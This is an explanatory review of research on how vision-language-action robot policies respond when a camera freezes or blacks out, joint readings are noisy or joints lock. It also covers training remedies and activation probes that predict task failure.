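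To find out when the harm occurs, Lu and colleagues ran the vision-only policy on an assembly task but, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those the other policy computed from the same observations. This made little difference during steady movement, but success fell noticeably when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together. The camera image matters most at these moments, because the objects start in a different place each time and the gripper's own readings contain no information about them.

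The substitution shows when the second policy's actions are worse, but not that they are worse because the policy neglects the picture. Another test supports that explanation more directly. The researchers froze the visual part of the trained network and trained a new output stage on its output alone. The new stage succeeded on 61 percent of assembly trials, compared with 74 percent when they had corrected the imbalance during the original training.

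The proposed cause is the way the two parts of the network learn together. In simplified form, the predicted action â is the sum of a joint contribution and a camera contribution, â = g_joint + g_camera. If a is the demonstrator's action and the loss is (a − â)², each training step changes the camera weights in proportion to

(a − â) × ∂g_camera/∂(camera weights).

Suppose the correct action is 1. If neither the joint part nor the camera part contributes anything yet, the error is 1. If the joint part already contributes 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1, and the camera part receives an update only a tenth as large. The joint part tends to learn faster because its input is a short list of informative numbers. For example, a closing gripper changes one of those numbers directly but alters only a few pixels in the camera image.

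The remedy, GAP (Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance), shrinks the updates to the part of the network that processes joint data for moments when the robot's motion is about to change. It raised average success on the eight tasks to 80.7 percent, above the vision-only result. Joint data are therefore useful, and the imbalance comes from how the network learns to use them. GAP makes the policy use both sensors, but doesn't reward it for checking one against the other.

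Tang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *DIPOLE*, describe the same problem in policies that combine camera images with point clouds, which are sets of measured 3D positions. They call it modality collapse: the combined policy comes to depend on whichever input is easier to learn from. For an input B, the training signal is

∂L/∂θ_B = (∂L/∂c) (∂c/∂z_B) (∂z_B/∂θ_B),

where L is the loss, θ_B the weights of the encoder for B, z_B its output and c the combined representation. If c hardly depends on z_B, the middle factor is close to zero, so the encoder for B learns very little and remains of little use.

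To prevent this, Tang and colleagues randomly blank one of the two inputs during training. Without blanking, success on a box-closing task fell from 100 to 86 percent in the easiest setting and from 94 to 70 percent in a harder one. Blanking made no difference in the hardest setting, so collapse isn't inevitable. Blanking prepares a policy for a missing input, but a frozen picture is still present and looks normal.

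Unlike these experiments, one in *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a policy joint data and a picture that called for different actions. The policy, π0, controlled a real arm that had to put a cup in a box. The researchers closed the gripper too early, near the cup, so the joint data suggested a completed grasp while the picture showed an empty gripper. The arm went on to the box in 46 of 50 trials and returned to the cup in the other four. When the researchers replaced the joint data with zeros, the arm returned to the cup in 33 of 50 trials, but its success rate in normal use fell from 70 to 40 percent.

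Li and colleagues call this failure false completion. Formally, it occurs when a policy's actions have largely stopped changing, as if the task were finished, while the images show that the goal is unmet. They attribute it to a bias towards joint data, and the cup experiment supports this. The experiment is weaker evidence about faulty sensors, because both readings were true. The gripper was closed, and the cup was outside it. These readings conflict only on the assumption that a gripper closed at that point is holding the cup, which successful demonstrations would have repeatedly confirmed. Zeros are also an unusual input for a network trained on real joint angles, so they may have caused some of the loss in normal performance. In simulation, the same masking lowered π0's average on LIBERO only from 94.2 to 90.5 percent.

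The paper also introduces eight simulated tasks in which the object falls from the gripper, swaps places with a similar one, or moves to a new position along with its goal. π0 succeeded 36 percent of the time. ReViP, which adds a separate vision-language model to π0, succeeded 59 percent of the time, or 62 percent with a larger model. Once per action chunk, the added model takes in the picture and the instruction and produces notes such as "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm", which then adjust the policy's visual features. It receives no joint data, so its notes on progress depend on the picture alone. If that picture froze just after a successful grasp, the notes could be wrong too.

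A policy can also use the robot's starting pose as a shortcut. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied versions of GR00T controlling a humanoid robot that had to pick up an apple. From one starting pose, the robot repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Jung and Park traced this preference to two joints of the right arm by swapping joint values between poses. Training on more poses near one where the robot often failed raised success there from 30 to 75 percent. The pose also changes the camera images, so the shortcut could depend on those as well as the joint data.

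Relying on joint data can help a policy. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a small LIBERO policy that, without joint data, completed only 18 percent of Object tasks and 2 percent of long ones. When runs that this version had failed were restarted just before the grasp, the full policy completed 94 percent of them, and the version without joint data completed 6 percent. Yet the two versions were about equally accurate on recorded demonstrations, so similar accuracy there can hide large differences in how policies use their sensors.

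How strongly the picture affects the action may also vary across a network's layers. *STAR* (2026) finds that visual evidence builds up in the action representations of VLA policies from the early to the middle layers, then fades in the late ones. Together, the studies support a limited version of the third premise. Training can make a policy rely heavily on one sensor, but how heavily depends on the policy and the task.

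### Would a longer memory help?

A longer history would at least include the run of identical pictures from a frozen camera, but extra inputs also give the policy new shortcuts to learn. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more information can make an imitation policy perform worse, because training doesn't distinguish the causes of the demonstrator's action from things that merely accompanied it.

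*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines one such shortcut, in which a "copycat" policy continues its own recent motion. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports that such policies sometimes do worse than those that receive only the latest observation. If a camera froze, a copycat policy would keep moving smoothly for a while and might appear to tolerate the fault.

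Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and point out that each known case has needed its own fix or costly further guidance from an expert. One of their examples is a driving policy that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

A short history can still help. In the kitchen experiments by Zhao and colleagues, giving one version of π0.5 the last eight sets of proprioceptive readings (the poses of the hand and the base, and the gripper's finger positions) raised its success on multi-step tasks from 28.2 to 39.0 percent. A control version given eight copies of the current readings reached only 30.8 percent, so most of the gain came from information about the past. The rise was smaller with joint angles as input, from 31.4 to 36.2 percent. Much longer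 histories, of up to 96 sets, reduced success, especially on tasks with knobs and switches.

These results show that a policy can learn to use its recent past when that improves its actions, but not that it learns to check its camera. Training on demonstrations with working sensors does little to reward such checking. Lu and colleagues' policies received five observations at a time, yet those with joint data still used the camera image poorly.

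Some remedies for shortcuts even make checking harder. Zhao, Lu and colleagues recommend removing proprioception altogether, which also removes the cross-check on the camera.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated faults

The strongest objection to the argument's conclusion is that reinforcement learning with simulated sensor faults would favour noticing whenever it leads to better results. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase the reward it receives for the results of its actions. If the simulator sometimes freezes a camera, those results include the effects of acting on an old picture.

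Practice in a simulator isn't enough if the sensors never fail. Lu and colleagues continued training some of their policies on newly collected experience, and those with joint data still scored lower than the vision-only versions, with 78 percent against 88 on assembly, 50 against 71 on bin-picking and 37 against 50 on threading. All the sensors worked in these tests, so the results don't show what practice with faults would achieve.

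The result would also depend on the reward. Suppose a completed job scores 1, a safe stop scores 0 and an accident scores −5. A fault occurs in 1 percent of jobs and always causes an accident if the arm carries on. Stopping in 90 percent of those cases adds an average of 0.045 to the reward per job, so the policy comes out ahead only if it also stops in fewer than about 4.5 percent of healthy jobs. If accidents carried no penalty, stopping would never increase the reward.

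Making faults too common creates the opposite problem. With a fault in every fifth job, a policy that always carries on averages 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so an arm that never moves scores higher. A policy that stops only for real faults would score higher than either, but training might settle on never moving first.

Training can therefore favour noticing if it includes suitable faults and rewards, and the argument's conclusion holds only for training that lacks them. This reward favours reacting and responding safely, but it does not train the policy to raise an alarm or identify the faulty sensor unless designers add an output for this and train it too. A simulator makes such training easier because the experimenter knows exactly which reading is false.

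## How vision-language-action policies behave when one sensor is wrong

Most tests of vision-language-action policies under sensor faults use policies trained on demonstrations with working sensors. A detailed study of camera faults by Suh and colleagues compares black images with frozen ones. A black image only removes evidence, but a frozen image contradicts the joint readings once the arm moves.

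### Black and frozen cameras

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO tasks, each once with proprioception and once without. This version of π0.5 receives the hand pose and finger positions as discrete values in the prompt, so its backbone, unlike π0's, can combine them with the images. The researchers then blacked out or froze one camera at the start of each run and left every other input intact. Each entry in the table is the percentage of tasks completed over 450 runs.

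| Policy | Joint data | Normal | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | No | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing did at least as much damage as blackout in every row. This is odd for the scene camera, because a frozen picture contains more useful information than a black one. Until the arm moves something, the frozen picture still shows every object in its true place. Only the robot's own image is out of date, and the joint data give the hand's current position. A policy that could detect that the picture was old should do at least as well with it as with a black image. But π0.5 with joint data scored 28.9 percent with a black image and 5.8 percent with a frozen one, which suggests that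 it kept relying on the outdated part of the picture.

### Contact, speed and drops

A low success rate could mean that the arm stopped safely or that it ran into things, so Suh and colleagues recorded several kinds of physical trouble. The next table shows these as percentages of 150 runs for π0.5 with joint data on the Spatial tasks, again with faults from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons for about a quarter of a second, and "too fast" means that some joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit.

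| Camera input | Success | Moved another object | High force | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

With the wrist camera frozen, the arm touched objects other than its target in 19.5 percent of time steps, compared with 1.4 percent when the camera was black. GR00T moved a joint too fast in 82.0 percent of runs with the frozen camera and 3.3 percent with the black one. Most of the blackout runs also failed, so the differences are probably not due only to failed runs lasting longer and leaving more time for accidents.

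The policies slowed down less when the scene picture was false than when it was missing. The average size of π0.5's movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58 with a black scene camera and to 0.71 with a frozen one. GR00T's fell from 0.80 to 0.54 with a black camera and to 0.67 with a frozen one. A policy that responded to contradiction with caution would probably slow down more with the frozen camera.

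Drops followed a different pattern, with more of them when the wrist camera went black than when it froze. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without joint data dropped the object in 28.7 percent of runs with a black camera and 6.7 percent with a frozen one, and GR00T without joint data did so in 42.7 and 6.7 percent. This is likely because a frozen image still shows an object between the fingers, which stays true while the grip holds, whereas a black image gives no sign that the gripper is holding anything. Joint data include the finger positions, and adding them reduced the drop rates with a black camera to 4.0 percent for π0.5 and 6.7 percent for GR00T. The remaining difference between black and frozen wrist cameras could be chance.

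### Commands that start out normal

A frozen sensor takes time to affect the robot's motion. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command in a faulty run with the direction of the command at the same moment in a matching healthy run. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction. These are the median scores for the policies with joint data.

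| Fault from the start | π0.5, first second | π0.5, after 2.5–4 seconds | GR00T, first second | GR00T, after 2.5–4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Scene frozen | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Wrist black | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Wrist frozen | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

A frozen scene camera keeps showing the arm at its starting point. That picture is nearly right for the first second, so a policy that follows it moves normally at first. These policies output small movements instead of destinations, so the same picture can later produce the same step repeatedly and carry the arm past the object. This would explain why π0.5 came close to the limit of a joint's range in 85.3 percent of runs with a frozen scene camera and 2.0 percent of runs with a black one.

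A low score later in the run doesn't show that the command was wrong, because once the arm is in a different position from the healthy run, even a sensible correction would point in a different direction from the healthy run's command. The early scores are easier to interpret. They show that a monitor watching only the policy's commands would have had almost no evidence of the fault during the first second.

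Blackout sometimes changed behaviour immediately. With a black wrist camera image and no joint data, GR00T's score was only 0.50 in the first second. Policies without joint data often closed the gripper too early.

### Does joint data help less against a false picture?

If a policy compared its sensors, joint data should be especially useful when a picture is false, because the policy could use them to detect the error. The results at first suggest the opposite. The table shows the change in success on the Spatial tasks, in percentage points, between the version without joint data and the version with it.

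| Fault | π0.5, from the start | π0.5, after gripper closes | GR00T, from the start | GR00T, after gripper closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black | +10.6 | +38.7 | +12.0 | +7.4 |
| Scene frozen | +1.4 | −0.6 | +6.6 | +1.3 |
| Wrist black | +21.3 | +57.3 | +8.0 | +38.0 |
| Wrist frozen | −0.7 | +26.6 | 0.0 | +16.7 |

The gain from joint data, in percentage points, was smaller under freezing in all eight comparisons, but success under freezing was mostly close to zero, which left little room for a difference. Across all three task suites, joint data raised π0.5's successes from 1 to 26 out of 450 runs with a frozen scene camera, and from 41 to 130 with a black one. The proportional improvement was larger with the frozen camera, although it rests on a single success in the comparison group.

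Success rates rise well above zero when the fault begins after the grasp, at least for the wrist camera. With that camera frozen, π0.5 completed 69.3 percent of tasks with joint data and 42.7 percent without, so joint data can help a good deal when an image is out of date. This is the mildest kind of false image, though, because the held object moves with the wrist camera and looks much the same while it is carried. With the scene camera frozen after the grasp, success stayed below 10 percent for all four policies, and joint data made almost no difference.

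The clearest counterexample comes from tests on a real arm. Suh and colleagues had a WidowX arm put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. When the scene camera was frozen from the start, π0.5 succeeded five times with joint data and never without it. If joint data made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 3 percent of the time. When the scene camera was black, π0.5 succeeded nine times with joint data and never without it. The difference between nine and five is small enough to be chance, so these trials don't show that joint data helped less when the picture was frozen than when it was black. When the wrist camera was frozen or black, the policy with joint data failed every trial.

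The real arm may have coped better because its policy, unlike the simulated arm's, output target joint positions. An unchanging picture would tend to produce an unchanging target, and the arm would stop when it got there. The simulated arm tended to run towards its joint limits, and the real trials didn't consistently reproduce this, which fits the explanation. But the task, robot and training data also differed.

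Joint data can replace a camera's view of the robot but not its view of the objects, because they contain nothing about where the objects are. The researchers hid parts of the scene from one camera while leaving the physics unchanged. When they removed the arm's segments and the gripper's palm from the scene view, π0.5 completed 18.7 percent of tasks without joint data and 63.3 percent with them. When they removed the objects from the wrist view, it completed 2.7 percent either way.

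In a further experiment, a simple program checked whether each image was identical to the one before and, if so, replaced the image's internal representation with an average computed from normal images. With the scene camera frozen from the start, this raised the number of successful runs for π0.5 with joint data from 9 to 102 out of 150. The wrist camera, joint data and a generic stand-in for the scene were therefore enough for the policy to succeed in most runs. Much of the damage had come from the frozen image itself, which prevented the policy from using its other inputs.

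The program, rather than the policy, detected the fault here, and it relied on simulated images repeating exactly. When the wrist camera froze around the time of the grasp, replacing its picture cut successes from 103 to 71, evidently because the old picture was still useful.

### Training with blacked-out cameras

Suh and colleagues also trained policies to cope with blackout by replacing some training images with black ones and keeping the demonstrator's actions. The training included no frozen images, so the frozen columns below test whether the benefit extends to them. The policy is π0.5 with joint data, and the figures are percentages of Spatial tasks completed.

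| Images blacked out in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene, 10% | 91.0 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene, 20% | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist, 20% | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Training with blackouts also helped substantially when the scene camera froze, but the pattern looks more like reduced reliance on that camera than recognition of a fault. If only the scene camera ever fails in training, a policy can learn to depend on the wrist camera all the time, which also protects it from a frozen scene image. That should make it more vulnerable to wrist faults, and success rates in the wrist-blackout column do drift downwards. If either camera may fail in training, the policy still has to use both. It can tell which one to ignore when an image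 is black, but a frozen image gives no such cue. Consistent with this, blacking out the scene camera in 10 percent of training examples gave 34.3 percent success under scene freezing when that was the only training fault, but 12.7 percent when training also included wrist-camera failures.

The same effect was stronger in GR00T. On the Object tasks, its success rate with a frozen scene camera rose from zero to 75.3 percent after training with blackouts of the scene camera alone, but only to 0.7 percent after training with blackouts of both cameras.

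Joint data can help a great deal when a camera gives a false picture, once a policy has learned to depend less on that camera. After scene-only training, GR00T reached 6.7 percent on Spatial under scene freezing without joint data and 58.0 percent with it. For π0.5 with wrist training and a frozen wrist camera, joint data raised the result from 0.0 to 30.0 percent. The small gains from joint data in policies without this training reflect how those policies used their inputs more than what the joint readings could contribute.

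Giving joint data more influence didn't work. When the researchers increased π0.5's attention to its joint tokens during a scene blackout, success fell steadily from 24.7 percent to zero. Copying the attention levels of a blackout-trained policy into an ordinary one raised success only from 22.0 to 26.7 percent. Transplanting the trained policy's whole language backbone raised it from 22.7 to 90.0 percent, while transplanting the action expert gave 26.0 percent. Most of what the trained policy had learned was therefore in the backbone, though the experiment doesn't show what it was.

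Better task performance didn't always make the arm safer. When the scene camera froze, π0.5 disturbed another object in 25.3 percent of runs without scene-blackout training and 6.0 percent with it, still above the 1.3 percent of healthy runs. In the version without joint data, wrist-blackout training made excessive speed less common when the wrist camera froze, but contact with other objects rose from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of time steps.

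Training on old images helped little in one experiment. The researchers continued training the released LIBERO version of π0.5 with some images replaced by earlier ones, mostly up to two seconds old. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 0 to 7.3 percent, and with a frozen wrist camera it stayed at zero. This version receives no joint data, so it could compare a frozen camera's images only with those from the other camera. The experiment does not show how the same training would affect a policy that also receives joint data.

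### When the two cameras disagree

Suh and colleagues also ran something close to the test for reaction described earlier, in which an experimenter mixes readings from two situations. They gave the policies one picture with the target in its original place and another with the target shifted by three centimetres, and recorded the resulting motion without carrying it out. The score for each camera is

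P = (u_mixed − u_original) · (u_shifted − u_original) / |u_shifted − u_original|².

Here u_original is the motion when both cameras show the original scene, u_shifted is the motion when both show the shift, and u_mixed is the motion when only the camera in question shows it. A score of 0 means this camera had no effect along the direction of the change in motion from u_original to u_shifted, and 1 means it produced the full change alone.

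π0.5 with joint data relied more on the wrist camera and less on the scene camera when the hand was close to the target. With the hand less than six centimetres away, the median score was 0.87 for the wrist camera and 0.03 for the scene camera. Between 24 and 40 centimetres away, the scores were 0.61 and 0.38. This makes sense because the wrist camera has the better view up close.

If a policy always blends its cameras with fixed weights, its two scores add up to exactly 1. The medians for π0.5 add up to between 0.89 and 0.99, depending on distance, and those for GR00T with joint data add up to between 0.94 and 0.99. At any given distance, both policies therefore behave much like a weighted average and show little response to the disagreement itself. This evidence is rough, because medians don't necessarily add up the way individual scores do, and the formula misses any change of motion in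 other directions. Three centimetres is also a small conflict, and even an observer who weighs whether two signals share a cause will usually blend them when the gap is small.

### Noise in the reported hand pose

The experiments described so far falsify camera input. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests errors in the hand position and orientation that the policy receives. The benchmark keeps the LIBERO tasks unchanged and alters the robot's hardware and set-up in 11 ways, each at five levels. One alteration adds random errors to the hand readings, with a standard deviation of one centimetre and two degrees at the middle level. Average success over eight policies was 0.931, compared with 0.932 without any disturbance.

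For most of these policies, the result reflects how little they use the reported pose. Two of the eight, NORA and MolmoAct, never receive it, so their results didn't change. Others receive it but hardly respond. With the largest errors tested, five centimetres and eight degrees, OpenVLA-OFT's first action changed by about 7 percent of its usual size, and its success rate fell from 0.966 to 0.947. Even when Cui and colleagues corrupted its reported pose completely, it completed 97 percent of Spatial tasks, the same as without the corruption.

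Sources disagree about whether π0.5 takes the hand pose as input. Cui and colleagues list its released LIBERO version among the policies that receive the pose, whereas Suh and colleagues found that this version doesn't use it. The measurements fit Suh and colleagues' finding. Corrupting the pose changed the policy's first action by no more than its ordinary random variation, and the success rate went from 0.969 to 0.968.

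X-VLA, a policy that outputs target positions for the hand instead of small movements, does use the reading. Its success fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the heaviest level. Of the eight policies, it scored worst on this test and most clearly depends on the reading, which could expose a faulty camera.

The researchers point out that the benchmark's noise test understates the harm of a real encoder fault, because the controller that moves the arm still receives the true pose. In a control experiment with OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks, they added the same noise to the controller's own estimate of the arm's state. At two centimetres of noise, the success rate was 0.470, compared with 0.960 when only the policy received the noisy reading.

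The same benchmark also tests the bumped camera described in the discussion of calibration. Turning the scene camera by ten degrees reduced average success to 0.596, and moving it 20 degrees around the workspace reduced it to 0.448. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on varied camera views, did better on moved cameras (0.787 against 0.590, averaged over all levels). It did no better when the arm moved in a slightly rotated direction on each command, a fault that doesn't directly change the images.

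### Pictures that look damaged

Many robustness studies damage the image visibly, which is an easier problem than a frozen image because the fault shows in the image itself. The effect of visible damage varies widely. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on ten long LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded 90 percent of the time with undamaged images. Its success rate fell to 2 percent when black horizontal lines covered half the image, to 68 percent with simulated water drops on the lens, and to 87 percent with strong random noise.

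The researchers then placed a separate network in front of the policy to turn damaged pictures back into clean ones. This raised success under the heavy lines to 87 percent without any retraining of π0.5. Although the repair network had trained on the same kinds of damage, it lowered π0.5's success under random noise from 87 to 79 percent. It also lowered the success of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, by about ten points even on clean pictures. A frozen picture is already clean, so a network trained this way would presumably pass it on unchanged.

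In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of disturbances, 17 in all, affecting images, actions, instructions and surroundings. Most of the image disturbances lower the picture's quality. Shifting and rotating the image come closest to a contradiction, because they change where the gripper appears to be. π0 completed 74.6 percent of tasks with shifted images and 73.3 percent with rotated ones, compared with 96.0 percent under normal conditions and 20.8 percent with dead pixels.

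The policies were most sensitive to errors in their actions. Random errors of 2.5 percent of the largest permitted action cut π0's success rate to 52.4 percent, and errors of 5 percent made it fail completely. A constant bias in the actions cut its success rate to 23.0 percent. In these tests the arm doesn't do what the policy commanded, though the sensors correctly report what it did.

Guo and colleagues also propose RobustVLA, which trains the policy to produce the demonstrator's action from both clean and damaged inputs and to withstand errors in its own actions. Average success over the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6 to 76.6 percent, and success with dead pixels reached 93.8 percent. They reason that the best action should stay the same because the damage doesn't change the task. This is right when an image has some dead pixels, but when an image misrepresents the scene, the best action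 may be to stop. The training gives the policy no practice at stopping, because it teaches the policy to act the same way whatever happens to its inputs.

### Locked and stiff joints

A broken joint creates a different mismatch. Every sensor remains accurate, but the robot's motion no longer matches the command. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm at a time. π0.5's success rate, averaged over the seven joints, fell from 96.6 to 48.4 percent. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since locking one particular joint made many tasks impossible. But greatly increasing a joint's friction, which leaves every task physically possible, still reduced the average to between 55 and 61 percent.

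The researchers also tested whether a policy can recover once the fault is gone. They locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The policy finished the task less often the longer the fault had lasted. By the time the joint was released, the arm was in positions unlike those in the demonstrations. If sensor faults work the same way, a camera that freezes for a long time may start working again too late for the policy to finish the task, and an earlier warning would be more useful.

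The robot's own readings contained evidence of the broken joint. Jo and colleagues trained a small network on recent joint movements, and its internal representations formed separate clusters according to which joint was faulty. Clusters also formed for stiff joints, although the rest of the method was trained only on locked ones. A second network used these representations to correct the policy's movements, raising average success with a locked joint from 48.4 to 55.2 percent. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, the policy failed every trial without correction and succeeded in most trials with it.

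Identifying the fault was not enough to improve performance. A conventional correction that was given the exact joint that was locked, and adjusted each movement to compensate, scored 46.8 percent, slightly below the policy alone. It reduced the error in each step but let the arm drift away from the kind of path the policy had learned.

### Instructions that conflict with the scene

Some research on "conflict" in these policies concerns faulty instructions. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on tasks that made no sense, for example because the instruction named an object that wasn't there, contradicted itself or required something physically impossible. The sensors all worked in these tests. A policy could pass by comparing the instruction with an image, even if it couldn't compare an image with joint angles, so the results can't show whether policies notice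 sensor faults.

In the benchmark, policies often ignored the conflict and did the original task anyway. π0.5 did so in 77.2 percent of the conflicting cases, compared with 94.5 percent success when the instruction was valid. OpenVLA did so in only 22.5 percent, partly because of what Hou and colleagues call failed persistence, in which the policy keeps pursuing the task and fails for some other reason. They took the cases in which a policy had completed the valid task but not the conflicting one and compared the two motions. On average, OpenVLA still made 69 percent of its normal approach towards the original object, and its commands were only 37 percent weaker.

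The same caution applies to a frozen camera, where readers could mistake a success rate near zero for evidence that the policy avoided acting on bad data. The forces and joint speeds that Suh and colleagues recorded rule out that explanation for many of the runs.

Hou and colleagues prompted each policy to check whether the task made sense and to hold back if it didn't. This didn't reliably help either, and no policy changed in the intended direction on all four of their measures of motion. With the prompt, π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, completed conflicting tasks 20.8 percentage points less often, but its success rate on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points.

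## Whether the network carries a readable sign of the conflict

A policy that keeps relying on a frozen camera may still encode the conflict in its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. If it does, engineers could add an alarm without retraining the policy. Researchers usually test for this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts something the experimenter already knows.

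### What a probe can show

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the policy unchanged. For the frozen camera, an experimenter would record h at many moments with matching and mismatched readings, train the probe on some tasks and test it on others. The matching and mismatched groups should contain the same pictures and joint angles, paired differently. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by recognising pictures of the arm in its starting position.

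If the probe works on new tasks, the activations contain information about the mismatch. But the policy may not use this information, or even have compared the readings. Suppose one activation holds the gripper position calculated from the joints, 0.40 metres, and another holds the position estimated from the picture, 0.46 metres. A probe that gives them weights of −1 and +1 would output the 0.06-metre gap, even if the policy never subtracts one position from the other.

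Training a linear probe to classify whether the sensors conflict is a stricter test, because the gap between the two positions can be positive or negative. No weighted sum of the positions is high for gaps of +6 and −6 centimetres but low for a gap of zero, so the probe can succeed only if the network has already computed something like the size of the gap. A probe with several layers can compute the size itself, so its success would show only that the network carries both positions.

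### Predicting failure from activations

Several research groups have built monitors that use the activations of VLA policies to predict whether a task will fail. Predicting failure is different from detecting a sensor conflict, since a cup can slip while every sensor works. A correct failure alarm also doesn't identify a faulty sensor.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five long LIBERO tasks from 57 to 17 percent. They recorded activations at three of the network's 32 layers and trained a linear probe to pick out the last steps before each failure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 within failed runs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen step from just before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier step,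 so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when they jittered the image slightly reached only 0.496.

The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have relied partly on features specific to those runs. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They also warn that the probe may respond to image quality or to progress through the task, and that the failure times come from automatic rules that nobody has checked by hand.

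The alarm threshold was set so that 95 percent of the scores from runs with an undamaged image fell below it. The probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run, because each run has many steps. Some of these warnings may have been right, since OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. But its only sensor input is a single camera image, so the probe can't have detected a conflict between two sensors.

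Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations to estimate how much of a task remains. Successful demonstrations supply the labels automatically, because at time t in a demonstration of length T the remaining share is 1 − t/T. While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain according to the clock:

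score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes ten seconds, 40 percent should remain after six. An estimate of 90 percent then gives a score of 0.5, meaning that the robot is far behind schedule.

In simulation, the monitor caught 19 percent of failures by halfway through the run, 54 percent by three quarters and 64 percent by the end, with false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. Each check took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for a separate video model with four billion parameters. On a real arm, the AUROC was 0.78 overall but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill even when the policy's actions are normal, and that a spill takes up little of the picture. Yet the probe scored 0.84 on pouring when they trained it without that task,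 so scores based on 20 runs per task are clearly unstable.

The progress score is a kind of residual, since it compares an estimate from the network with elapsed time. A frozen scene camera might well trigger the alarm, because the old picture keeps showing an early stage of the task. But an arm that had dropped the cup could produce the same score, so an operator couldn't tell from the alarm that the camera needed checking.

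### Setting the alarm

An alarm is most useful before the mistake happens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a monitor for π0.5 and GR00T. Its nonlinear probe includes a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and trains only on the part of each failed run before the failure. Google's Gemini model labelled the failure times from video.

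On kinds of manipulation absent from training, VLA-TuG detected 39 percent of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40 percent. The strongest earlier learned monitor detected 30 percent. On a real arm with a new task, VLA-TuG detected 26 percent and the earlier monitor 25 percent.

Many monitors set their thresholds only to limit false alarms. VLA-TuG can also require a minimum share of failures to be caught in time, and it accepts a threshold only if a statistical test on separate runs supports both targets. If no threshold passes, it returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, a benchmark that varies the conditions of manipulation tasks. In the other experiments, both targets were always met on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in only 40 to 86 percent of those experiments, depending on the target.

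The two targets together also put a floor under the share of alarms that are correct. If a share q of runs fail, and the monitor catches at least a share β of failures and flags at most a share α of successful runs, then

share of alarms that are correct ≥ qβ / [qβ + (1 − q)α].

On LIBERO-X, where 58 percent of runs failed, the guaranteed share of correct alarms was between 58 and 71 percent. The guarantee would be weaker for a robot that failed less often. With β at 50 percent, α at 20 percent and failures in 5 percent of runs, the formula guarantees only that at least 12 percent of alarms are correct.

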